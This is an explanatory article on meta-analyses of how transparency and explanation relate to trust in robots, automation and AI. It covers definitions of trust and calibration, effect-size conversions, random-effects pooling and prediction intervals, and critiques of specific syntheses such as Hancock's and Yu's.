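# Transparency and explainability as predictors of trust in meta-analyses of automation and AI

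## What trust and transparency mean, and how studies of them are pooled

In research on automation and artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means how far a system's workings, reasons, limits or uncertainty are apparent to the person using it. Designers often build it in to increase trust, but it may not have that effect, and more trust may not be desirable. Many experiments and surveys have examined the link between transparency and trust, with differing results. Researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies statistically. The early meta-analyses covered robots and other automation, and the later ones covered AI. Those on AI mostly find a small to moderate positive association that varies widely from study to study. The meaning of such an average depends on how the researchers defined trust and transparency and how they calculated it.

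### Trust and its neighbours

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Much of the field uses this definition. Suppose a driver with a flight to catch is using a navigation app. She does not know what the traffic ahead is like, and a bad route will make her miss the flight. Her trust is her attitude that the app will get her to the airport in time.

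Writers often confuse trust with reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness. Reliance is behaviour, such as a driver leaving the motorway when her navigation app shows a turn. Acceptance is her willingness or decision to use the app at all, and she may accept an app whose routes are poor. Trustworthiness is a property of the app, and depends on how good its routes are and under what conditions.

Lee and See took the separation of attitude from behaviour from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The driver believes that the app has live traffic data, so she trusts it, intends to follow it, and does so unless she is in the wrong lane. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, instead called trust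 a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. A questionnaire might measure the attitude with "This app is dependable" and the intention with "I would follow this app's route", and a synthesis may average answers to both as "trust".

Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, describe SWORD, a robot system sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations.

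Factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge, but social barriers kept them from asking the experts. Interviews of this kind can show that people sometimes rely more on a source they trust less, but not how common this is.

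Whether more trust is a good thing depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Their examples of overtrust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In an example of distrust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

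A person's trust in a system may be right on average but not track differences between situations, which Lee and See call poor resolution. A person may also trust the system as a whole when they should judge particular functions separately. A driver with well-calibrated trust would rely on a navigation app on motorways but doubt it in an old town centre with many new one-way streets, if its maps of the centre are out of date.

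Whether a rise in trust is good therefore depends on where trust stood before. More trust helps a driver who has been ignoring a good app, but harms one who already follows a bad app without looking at the road signs. For this reason, Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to know when to use it.

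The same distinction applies to behaviour. Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured these errors directly, and they warn that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Counting how often people agree with the system does not reveal this either, because someone who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system will do well but may be unable to tell which recommendations to refuse.

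### What researchers call transparency

There is even less agreement on transparency than on trust. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, a paper about large language models, note that no agreed definition exists. They describe four approaches that developers and researchers take: documenting a model, publishing the results of its evaluations, explaining its outputs, and communicating its uncertainty. Studies of trust add something different in kind, which is the user's own impression of how transparent a system is. In terms of the navigation app, "transparency" can refer to any of the following:

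- General information about the system. The app has a page that describes where its traffic data come from, how often its arrival times have been right and which roads it covers badly.
- Reasons for one output, which is what "explanation" means here. The app displays "accident on the ring road, 20 minutes' delay" next to the route it proposes.
- Stated confidence. The app gives the arrival time as "between 14:10 and 14:35", or marks a route as uncertain.
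- Perceived transparency. The driver reads the statement "I understand how this app chooses routes" and picks a number from 1 to 7.

There is no reason to expect these to have the same effect on trust. Liao and Vaughan distinguish a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of how it works, which are useful for different decisions. An app's record of past arrival times helps a driver decide whether to use it. The note about the accident helps her judge this particular route, especially if she has just heard on the radio that the ring road is clear. Stated confidence can be expected to lower trust in some cases, and rightly, since an accurate report of uncertainty is a reason to be careful.

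A rating of perceived transparency is further from the design of the system than the other three. The app may offer a long page of documentation that nobody opens, or a confident one-line reason that leaves people feeling informed without telling them much. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, instead divides transparency by the quality of the information: whether the system discloses how or why it reached a decision, whether the information is accurate, whether a person with little technical knowledge can understand it, and whether it fits that person's characteristics or preferences. Two studies may both count as studies of "disclosure" but differ in how accurate, understandable and personally suited the information is.

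Official guidance on AI tends to take for granted that transparency increases trust. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's AI risk management framework, which the agency is now revising, lists transparency among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and states that it "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding. That is an empirical claim about users, of the kind the meta-analyses test. NIST also cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, though it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is. This matters for calibration because it implies that good transparency should sometimes lead people to trust a system less.

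### Effect sizes

Studies of trust use different questionnaires, so a meta-analyst must convert each result to an effect size on a common scale before averaging them. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, sorts effect sizes into two families, and both appear in this literature.

Surveys usually yield a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two variables move together, such as drivers' ratings of an app's transparency and of their trust in it. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one variable that is associated with variation in the other, so r = .20 corresponds to 4 per cent.

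Experiments usually yield a standardized mean difference, d. The researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's and divides by the standard deviation, the typical distance of individual scores from their group's average. Suppose drivers rate their trust in the app on a 7-point scale. Those who see reasons for each route average 5.15, those who see only the route average 4.50, and the standard deviation is 1.2. Then d = 0.65/1.2, or about .54. The division cancels the questionnaire's units, so studies with 7-point and 9-point scales can be averaged together.

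When the two groups are of equal size, either measure converts into the other:

r = d/√(d² + 4)

d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

The 4 comes from squaring d/2. When trust is measured in standard deviations, the variance within each group is 1. The two group averages are d apart, and each is d/2 from the overall average, which adds d²/4 to the total variance. Group membership therefore accounts for a share of the variance equal to r² = (d²/4)/(1 + d²/4), which simplifies to d²/(d² + 4). The second formula gives d = .40/√.96, or about .41, for r = .20, and d = .52/√.9324, or about .54, for r = .26.

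Lakens lists the usual labels for d (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) and calls them arbitrary. A more natural way to read d is as a "common language effect size", the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the difference between two such people, measured in those standard deviations, has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Psychometrica, a website about psychological statistics, gives the same formula.

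At d = .54, a random person who saw the transparent system trusts it more than a random person from the control group about 65 times in 100. With no effect, the figure would be 50. For comparison, *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* repeats an example in which a random young man is taller than a random young woman 92 per cent of the time.

| r | d | Times in 100 that the person from the higher-scoring group scores higher |
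|---|---|---|
| .10 | .20 | 56 |
| .20 | .41 | 61 |
| .26 | .54 | 65 |
| .30 | .63 | 67 |
| .40 | .87 | 73 |
| .50 | 1.15 | 79 |

The conversion is simple to calculate but easy to overuse. Pustejovsky (2014), in *Converting from d to r to z*, points out that conversion formulas depend on the study's design and that analysts cannot simply reverse them. If a survey correlates two ratings at r = .20, converting the result to d = .41 puts it on a familiar scale. But the survey did not compare two groups of people, so the figure of 61 in 100 only helps readers picture the size of the relationship.

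Some syntheses also report a corrected correlation, ρ, because measurement error in questionnaires weakens the correlations between them. The correction divides r by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both have a reliability of .80, an observed r of .20 becomes a ρ of .25. The correction alone can therefore produce a difference between ρ in one synthesis and r in another.

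### Pooling, and the spread around the average

The pooled effect is a weighted average of the studies' effect sizes. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), in the Cochrane handbook, describes the usual method, which gives each study a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how imprecise its estimate is. Larger studies have smaller standard errors and so count for more. Suppose one experiment on the navigation app has 400 participants, a standard error of about .10 and d = .20, and another has 100 participants, a standard error of about .20 and d = .80. Their weights are 100 and 25, and the weighted average is (100 × .20 + 25 × .80)/125 = .32.

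That calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that both experiments estimate the same true effect. This assumption is hard to defend for transparency, where one team tests a route explanation and another tests a robot's status display. A random-effects analysis instead assumes that true effects vary between studies, usually following a normal distribution with variance τ² (tau squared) and standard deviation τ. The analyst adds τ² to each study's own variance before computing the weights. If τ² is .09, the weights become 1/(.01 + .09) = 10 and 1/(.04 + .09) = 7.7, so the small experiment counts for nearly as much as the large one, and the average moves from .32 to .46. Deeks and colleagues warn that when small studies report larger effects because the disappointing ones went unpublished, random-effects weighting distorts the average more than fixed-effect weighting does.

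Variation between true effects is called heterogeneity. Most syntheses describe it with I², the percentage of the variability between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. Deeks and colleagues offer rough bands for reading I², with 75 to 100 per cent as "considerable". The bands overlap, and *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I 2 in Meta‐Analysis* (2026) cautions against using them as decision rules. A more serious problem is that I² is a proportion, so it rises with study size even when the true effects vary by the same amount. If τ², the variance of the true effects, is .09 and each study has 100 people, I² is about .09/(.09 + .04), or 69 per cent. With 400 people in each study, it would be about .09/(.09 + .01), or 90 per cent.

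Readers are also apt to mistake the confidence interval for a measure of spread. It describes how precisely the analyst has located the average, and it shrinks as studies accumulate, however much they disagree. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) makes the point that neither the confidence interval nor I² conveys the range of the effects. A prediction interval does. It is the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is

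M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where M is the pooled average, SE its standard error, and t a multiplier slightly above 2 when there are a few dozen studies.

Suppose a meta-analyst pools 30 experiments with 100 participants each and finds an average of d = .41 with τ = .30. The standard error of the average is about .066. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .28 to .54, well above zero, so an abstract would report that transparency raises trust. The prediction interval runs from −.22 to 1.04, so adding an explanation to a new system might raise trust a great deal, hardly change it, or lower it. If the true effects follow a normal curve, roughly 9 in 100 of them are below zero.

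Prediction intervals depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, and they can be far too wide or too narrow when there are only a few studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) also advises interpreting them cautiously. They are still the most direct answer to a designer's question about what will happen in the next system, which an average and its confidence interval alone do not answer.

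When results vary widely across studies, analysts can also look for causes, for instance by comparing explanations with general information, or robots with software. Deeks and colleagues give weight only to comparisons that analysts planned before seeing the results, and treat even those with caution. Comparisons devised afterwards can do little more than suggest hypotheses.

### Association and cause

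The syntheses draw on correlational and experimental studies, which support different conclusions. Suppose that drivers who rate their navigation app as more transparent also trust it more. Seeing the reasons for a route may have made them trust the app, but it is just as possible that drivers who already trusted the app rated it highly on everything, including transparency. Reliably good routes or a driver's fondness for technology could also raise both ratings. Pooling fifty such surveys narrows the confidence interval around the correlation but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

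An experiment deals with most of this by random assignment. If chance alone decides which drivers see reasons for each route, the groups should be alike in their fondness for technology and past experience, and a difference in trust beyond what chance would produce comes from what the researcher changed. But the researcher may have changed more than transparency. A display with reasons also has more text and perhaps a map or a picture, and it may look more professional. Lee and See report that people's trust in websites often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what the site can do, such as photographs or a street address, and that pilots followed an aid's advice blindly more often when it included detailed pictures. So a positive d shows that one particular display produced higher trust scores than one particular alternative. Researchers need further evidence, such as a test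 of what participants learned about the system, to show that better understanding was the reason.

The size of an experimental effect also depends on how strong a contrast the researcher set up. Comparing a full explanation with a blank screen tends to give a larger d than comparing it with a short explanation. A survey correlation instead reflects how much people's ratings vary. Converting d to a correlation, or the reverse, does not remove that difference. Hancock and colleagues averaged correlational and experimental results separately.

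Random assignment also does not show whether the added trust was deserved. If every route in the experiment is good, any increase in trust looks like an improvement. To learn about calibration, researchers have to vary the app's quality as well as its transparency, or give drivers a mix of good and bad routes and record which ones they refuse.

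## Meta-analyses of trust in robots and automation

The earliest meta-analyses of trust in machines examined many possible influences on trust at once. The first, on robots, has no separate estimate for transparency, and the second, on automation in general, has none in its main results. Researchers began to pool experiments on transparency itself only in the 2020s, and two of these analyses point to different conclusions about how transparency affects performance.

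### Robots

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) set out to measure how strongly properties of robots, people and surroundings are associated with trust in a robot. They worked under a contract with the US Army Research Laboratory, which published a longer version as a report.

Hancock and colleagues had little research to pool. In the longer version, they describe collecting 168 articles and discarding 149. Of the discarded articles, 78 dealt with trust in something other than a robot, 42 contained no data, and 29 either did not measure trust as an outcome or gave too few figures to calculate an effect size. The remaining 19 appeared between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations and 11 studies supplied 47 experimental effects, with some papers supplying both.

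The team sorted the factors in these studies into three groups. Robot factors cover performance (such as reliability and false alarms) and attributes (such as personality, humanlike features and how near the robot is). Human factors include experience and personality, and environmental factors include culture and the type of task. The averages follow, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets where the team gave them.

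| Factors | Correlation (r) | Studies | Experimental difference (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .26 (.21 to .31) | 10 | .71 (.53 to .89) | 11 |
| Robot | .24 (.16 to .31) | 8 | .67 (.48 to .85) | 8 |
| Robot: performance | .34 (.25 to .43) | 5 | .71 | 2 |
| Robot: attributes | .03 (−.09 to .15) | 5 | .47 (.28 to .65) | 8 |
| Human | .09 (.00 to .19) | 7 | −.02 | 2 |
| Environment | .11 (.02 to .20) | 4 | .47 (.23 to .71) | 5 |

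Hancock and colleagues conclude that a robot's performance has the largest influence on trust. That would help calibration, since people who trust a robot more when it is more reliable are responding to what it can do. But attributes such as personality, which may be a poor guide to how well a robot works, also shifted trust by .47 on average in the experiments. The correlational studies found almost no such association.

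Some of these averages come from only two studies. The experimental figure for performance combines effects of .71 and .74, and Hancock and colleagues caution that it may not be stable. The two experiments on human factors found effects of +.01 and −.88, so their average of −.02 is of little use.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they account for sampling error but not for differences between studies. The interval for the overall correlation extends .05 either side of the average, about what a single study with all 1,228 participants would give. But the published variances imply that the true correlations vary between studies with a standard deviation of about .36. Accounting for this variation gives a standard error of about √(.14/10), or .12, and an interval of roughly .03 to .49. For performance, with five studies and a variance of .43, the same calculation gives −.23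 to .91. The correlational evidence that people trust reliable robots more is therefore much weaker than the published interval of .25 to .43 suggests. For the overall experimental average, the recalculated interval is about .41 to 1.01, which is still well above zero.

Even so, an overall average of this kind is hard to use. It combines the effects of a robot's reliability and personality, the user's culture and the complexity of the task, so a designer cannot use it to predict what changing any one of them would do. For some of these factors, the sign of the effect is also arbitrary. Reliability has a positive effect if people trust the more reliable robot more, but the sign of a difference between two cultures or two types of robot depends on which group the analyst subtracts from the other.

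None of the figures is an estimate for transparency. Hancock and colleagues searched databases for "robot" and "trust", then repeated the search with 21 further terms, such as "false alarm", "personality" and "workload". They did not include "transparency", "explanation" or "feedback". In the longer version, they also list candidate factors from the literature and from experts, and transparency is not on that list either. The closest entries are the robot's predictability and the mental models that teammates share, and the experts also suggested communication within the team. Several candidates have no estimate because the team found no usable studies of them.

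A few of the pooled studies covered topics close to transparency. Of the ten correlational papers, one by Mutlu and colleagues was about robots that communicate their intentions through seemingly unintentional behaviour, and one by Rau, Li and Li was about a robot's communication style. But their results were pooled into averages for broad groups of factors, which don't isolate an effect of transparency.

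Nearly all the studies measured trust by asking people about it once, after an interaction. Participants also had little to lose, because researchers either asked whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation or watched what they did in a simulation. For this reason, Hancock and colleagues call the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world.

### Automation in general

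Hancock and colleagues excluded studies of decision aids, software that recommends a course of action, because robots can move about and act on their surroundings. The distinction was less clear in practice, since titles of the included papers refer to pilots' opinions of cockpit automation and, for one of the two experiments on performance, to "multiple decision aids".

Schaefer, Billings, Hancock and colleagues extended the question from robots to all automation, first in a 2014 Army report and then in a journal article. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pools 164 experimental effects ("pairwise effects" in the article) from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Across all factors, the averages are g = .48 and r = .34. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples and has the same interpretation. A g of .48 corresponds to a common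 language effect size of about 63 in 100, compared with 69 in 100 for the .71 in the robot study.

For factors related to the automation itself, the averages are g = .53 and r = .41. These headline results include no separate figure for transparency, feedback, communication or cue design. Information a system gives its user would most naturally count as an automation-related factor, but so would the system's error rate, and the average does not separate the two.

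The result for human factors changed most. In 2011 the average experimental effect was −.02, from two studies, and Hancock and colleagues warned that a shortage of data might explain the lack of an effect. In 2016 the average was .49, although the correlation was still small at .16. Likewise, the lack of an estimate for transparency in these syntheses is not evidence that transparency has no effect.

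Hoff and Bashir's review (2015) discussed the research in prose and did not pool it. Short's master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (2026), cites the review for two points. The first is that some people are more trusting to begin with and so more likely to trust automation. This fits the larger effect of human-related factors found in 2016 better than the lack of one in 2011. The second is that people will not use an automated system they do not trust at all. If that is right, designers of unused systems have a reason to try to raise trust, whether or not the systems deserve it.

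By 2021 Hancock and another group of colleagues had updated the robot meta-analysis in *Evolving trust in robots*. In *Trust in AI*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Academies, Hancock (2021) shows the 2011 "triad" model beside a flower-shaped "evolved" model. He then presents a similar model of trust in AI, based on a meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues. He warns that people could use it to increase trust "even in malevolent systems", a risk that applies to any list of factors that raise trust.

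### Pooling studies of transparency

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) addressed transparency directly. They pooled studies in which researchers introduced transparency or increased its level, and they examined trust, reliance and errors. Their definition was broad: information that gives the user a better understanding of what the automation is doing and why. It covers an explanation of how the system works, the system's confidence in its own prediction, and the raw data behind that prediction. Short, whose thesis Wickens co-advised, reports these average effects:

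| Outcome | All tasks | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | .81 | .72 | 1.12 |
| Reliance | .45 | .22 | .92 |
| Errors | −.99 | −1.02 | −.44 |

If these are standardized mean differences, the effect on trust (.81) is large by the usual labels, with a common language effect size of about 72%. The effect on reliance is just over half as large. In a meta-analysis of automation reliability, Patton and Wickens (2024) similarly found that more reliable automation raised trust about twice as much as it raised reliance. Trust scores may therefore overstate how much people will change their behavior.

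The figures for failures are harder to interpret. When automation fails, people with well-calibrated trust should rely on it less, at least for the output that is wrong. In these studies, transparency instead raised trust and reliance more during failures than in routine work, and it reduced errors less than half as much. Errors did fall, so the extra information probably helped some people notice the failure or work around it. But the averages do not show whether people relied on the parts of the system that still worked or followed it when it was wrong, and the routine and failure averages may come from different studies.

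Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk based on her doctoral research at the University of Toronto, used stricter inclusion criteria. She accepted only randomized experiments in which people faced uncertainty and vulnerability and in which transparency meant disclosing information about the automation. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 38 measured trust, the most common outcome, and 30 measured task performance. She pooled only the task performance results and left trust for later work, so her synthesis provides no trust estimate to compare with the .81.

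Much of Rajabiyazdi's work went into deciding which experiments were comparable, because researchers use "transparency" to describe different comparisons. One researcher may compare a display of the system's status with no display, while another may add the system's reasons to a display that already shows its status. Rajabiyazdi grouped the comparisons by whether the researchers had added one type of information, two types, or more. She then calculated the effect size d for each study and averaged the results with a random-effects model.

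*Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a project summary, describes a meta-analysis of ten studies that gave no basis for concluding that transparency improves performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, since ten varied studies can easily miss a moderate benefit. The researcher had also not yet checked for publication bias or assessed the quality of the studies. Her own experiment, with 24 chemical engineering students, also produced no evidence that showing the reasons behind a prediction improved trust, reliance or performance.

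Sargent, Walters and Wickens had found a large drop in errors. The two syntheses need not contradict each other, because they pooled different studies and made different comparisons. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent, Walters and Wickens and lists their basis of comparison as "not specified". Pooling many varied studies gives a more precise average, but that average may not describe any particular design. Results from small groups of similar experiments are easier to interpret, though chance affects them more.

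One way around this problem is to combine experiments that share a task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined their own experiments, in which people choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a mission with the help of automated advice that is sometimes wrong. Across the group's experiments to date, when transparency was higher, people used the advice more accurately, worked faster, had a lower workload and trusted the automation more. Because some of the advice was wrong, greater accuracy alongside greater trust is better evidence than a rise in trust alone. But this evidence comes from a single task, and Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with the automation.

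*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, an experiment with the same kind of task, separates the extra information given to users from the system's recommendation. Earlier studies of transparency usually presented the two together, which may encourage people to defer to the system. Information without a recommendation might do more to support their own judgement.

More information also does not always help. Van de Merwe and colleagues' *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) reviewed 17 studies. According to Short, it found that transparency improved performance overall, but that adding more did not necessarily improve it further. Some studies found no gain in accuracy, though none found a statistically significant loss. Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence research organisation DST Group also found that the highest level of transparency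 did not always produce the best outcome.

### Why the advice came first

The advice to make automation transparent predates these estimates. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), call it a long-held principle of human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Under this principle, the interface should directly show users the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. The expected benefits are more effective reliance, more appropriate trust, better understanding and greater user satisfaction.

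One argument for transparency is that automating a task also hides it from the operator, who loses track of the situation, lets skills decline and may have to take control suddenly without knowing what has gone wrong. Rajabiyazdi lists these among the drawbacks of automation and describes transparency as a way of disclosing its "otherwise hidden complexity". Disclosure can also expose particular mistakes. In Short's example, a person who sees raw weather data that do not match the forecast can tell that the algorithm has made an error and correct for it.

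The argument is that transparency makes trust more appropriate, which need not raise it on average. Suppose transparency worked perfectly in 20 experiments, and people had trusted the system too little in ten and too much in the other ten. Trust would rise in the first ten and fall in the others, and the pooled effect could be zero. An average of .81 is equally hard to read as support for the principle without knowing how good the systems were.

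The argument for transparency implies that people will perform better, but van de Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet systematically documented the experimental support for the principle in safety-critical work. Rajabiyazdi concluded from her own synthesis that there is little evidence that the principle generalizes. Sargent, Walters and Wickens report a large reduction in errors, which is evidence against such a sceptical conclusion but does not show which kinds of information produce the benefit.

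The early meta-analyses may have made the advice to build transparent systems look better supported than it was. Hancock and colleagues concluded that factors related to the robot matter most for trust, and they welcomed this because designers can change those factors directly. They also called for training that encourages trust in specific robots. Designers could easily take these conclusions as support for transparency, which they also control, but the evidence concerned factors such as reliability, personality and proximity.

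People who shorten advice for practitioners also leave out its conditions. On the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website, the two-sentence summary of the article by Tatasciore and colleagues begins, "Greater system transparency improves human accuracy of automation use." In the article's two experiments, moving from low to high transparency made people faster but no more accurate. The support for the quoted claim comes from the combined analysis of the group's experiments with a single task.

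## Meta-analyses of trust in AI that include transparency among many factors

The first meta-analyses of trust in AI, like those on robots and automation, reported averages for many factors at once. By 2023 there were enough studies to calculate a separate average effect for transparency. That average is positive and modest, but the effect varies so much between studies that transparency probably lowers trust in some settings.

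### The first synthesis on AI

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023, online 2021), Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues pooled data from 65 articles. They grouped factors by whether they belonged to the person, the AI or the context the two share. Hancock, one of the team, had led a 2011 meta-analysis on robots that used a similar grouping. The team also separated people's characteristics from their abilities, and the AI's performance from its other attributes. They compared four uses of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body.

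According to Hancock's 2021 slides, the team included a study only if it came from a peer-reviewed journal or a conference, treated trust in AI as an outcome and reported enough figures to calculate an effect size. They left out participants under 18 and members of vulnerable groups, such as patients, so the averages omit some of the people whom AI errors could harm most.

Every group of factors predicted trust, as did many individual factors. The abstract mentions the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism (how human it seems), but not transparency. Kaplan and colleagues also note that some predictors have no bearing on how well the AI performs. Like a robot's personality, these factors can raise trust beyond what the system's performance justifies.

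The team expected designers to use the findings to build systems that elicit "higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". But designers cannot tell from a list of predictors whether a particular system should elicit more trust or less. Hancock called rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and wanted more studies to stabilize the results, especially on human-AI teams and on context.

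### A separate estimate for transparency

Yu analyzed more studies than Kaplan and colleagues. A search of seven databases for articles published up to April 2023 found 236 on individuals' trust in AI. Of these, 104 had usable data, from 120 independent studies with 592 effect sizes. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, Yu also included doctoral dissertations and studies that treated trust as a cause rather than an outcome.

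Another 67 articles, almost two-fifths of the 171 that met the other conditions, did not report statistics that Yu could convert to a correlation. If researchers more often leave out these statistics when they find no effect, the averages are too high.

The average correlation between transparency and trust is .25, based on 66 effects and 13,268 participants. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises it to .26 (95% confidence interval .21 to .31). In an experiment with two equal groups, one using a more transparent system, a correlation of .26 would mean that a randomly chosen person from that group would trust the system more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time (the common language effect size).

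The results vary a great deal, with an I² of 89 per cent. The effects are based on an average of about 200 participants each, so chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about .07, but the observed one is .20. Yu reports an 80 per cent credibility interval of .01 to .51, which is the range that should contain the middle 80 per cent of true correlations. Yu follows the convention that an effect generalizes across samples if this interval excludes zero.

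That convention is generous, because an 80 per cent interval leaves out a tenth of the true correlations at each end. A 95 per cent range built from the same spread is

.26 ± 1.96 × .20, or about −.13 to .65.

If the true correlations follow a normal curve, about one in ten is below zero. In terms of d, the range is from −.26 (a small fall in trust) to 1.71 (a very large rise).

### Why the correction changes so little

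Correcting for unreliable measurement usually raises a correlation noticeably. For social influence, a person's impression that people important to them think they should use the AI, the correction raises the average correlation from .50 to .57. An increase of this size would result if both questionnaires had a reliability of .88, since .50/√(.88 × .88) is .57.

Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation for transparency only from .25 to .26, because most of the studies were experiments. Yu gave every manipulated variable a reliability of 1, reasoning that researchers know without error which participants saw an explanation. With a trust questionnaire of reliability .88, the corrected correlation is then .25/√(1 × .88), or about .27. Yu also gave a reliability of 1 to trust measured with a single question or by behaviour, so in experiments that used those measures the correction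 leaves the correlation unchanged.

A reliability of 1 is reasonable for a record of who saw what, but it does not mean that people read or understood the explanation. People who ignored it reduce the difference between the groups, and the correction does not adjust for this. The estimate is therefore closer to the effect of offering transparency than to that of understanding the system. Single questions are also rarely perfectly reliable, so .26 may be slightly too low.

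When a study used a questionnaire but did not report its reliability, Yu filled in the average from other studies. Without these substitutions, 36 effects remain and the estimate is still .26.

### What the 66 effects contain

Later in the thesis, Yu lists works on transparency and what each examined. Some researchers gave reasons for an output, some displayed the AI's confidence in it, and some taught participants how machine learning works. Elofson, in 2001, revealed the rules of thumb that a software agent used. Liu, in 2021, tested both real reasons and "placebic" ones, which only restated the decision in other words.

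Other researchers compared two kinds of explanation, such as one about a particular case and one about the system in general. A correlation from such a study shows which explanation people trusted more, but not whether giving an explanation raises trust. Its sign depends on which explanation the analyst treats as more transparent. Yu codes type of explanation as a transparency variable, so some of the 66 effects may come from such comparisons.

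The estimate also depends on how factors are categorized. Yu lists "explainability" as an example of a different factor, the user's ability to understand the AI's output. That factor has an average correlation of .51 from three studies, with a confidence interval of −.14 to 1.16. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the interval mainly reflects how little data there is. A reader looking for evidence on explainable AI could easily miss this result because it appears under a heading about users.

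Yu describes the 66 effects as coming from 66 studies, but if the list of works on transparency is complete, they cannot all have come from different groups of people. The list has 36 entries, some of which are reviews, and the whole meta-analysis included only 16 more studies than articles. Even if all 16 extra studies were about transparency, the list would yield at most 52 independent studies. Treating the data as 36 independent results widens the confidence interval only to about .19 to .33, so the average is still clearly positive but less precise than it looks.

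### Checks for bias

Yu checked each average for outliers and publication bias. Removing the one influential outlier for transparency, an experiment by Tuncer and Ramirez, lowers the estimate to .25. Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, showed no clear sign of this for transparency (p = .091). The trim-and-fill method also showed no sign of missing unpublished studies.

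Yu also calculated that it would take 20,189 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average for transparency statistically non-significant. This calculation concerns only whether the average differs from zero, not how large it is. About 20 missing studies of ordinary size with no effect would be enough to lower it from .26 to .20.

The effect of transparency also varied with year of publication (p = .013). Four of the 24 tests of this kind in the thesis had p-values below .05, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Yu does not report whether the effect grew or shrank over time. The test probably treated years as separate categories, since a test for a steady trend across 66 effects would give a p-value of about .08 with the same statistic. The result is therefore weak evidence that people have become more or less responsive to transparency.

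### Surveys and experiments

Of the 66 effects, 61 come from experimental studies, which supply 95 per cent of the participants. These 61 effects average .25, while the five from correlational studies average .47. Yu also found higher averages in correlational studies for several other factors.

| Factor | Correlational studies (ρ) | Number | Experimental studies (ρ) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
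| Transparency | .47 (.12 to .81) | 5 | .25 (.20 to .30) | 61 |
| AI performance | .36 (.25 to .47) | 38 | .15 (.09 to .20) | 29 |
| Interaction quality | .42 (.08 to .77) | 6 | .09 (−.08 to .26) | 5 |
| Experience with AI | .47 (.16 to .77) | 5 | .09 (.00 to .18) | 19 |

The difference for transparency was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because one side of the comparison had only five correlational studies, with 659 participants. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −.1 to .6, so the two kinds of study may agree or differ widely.

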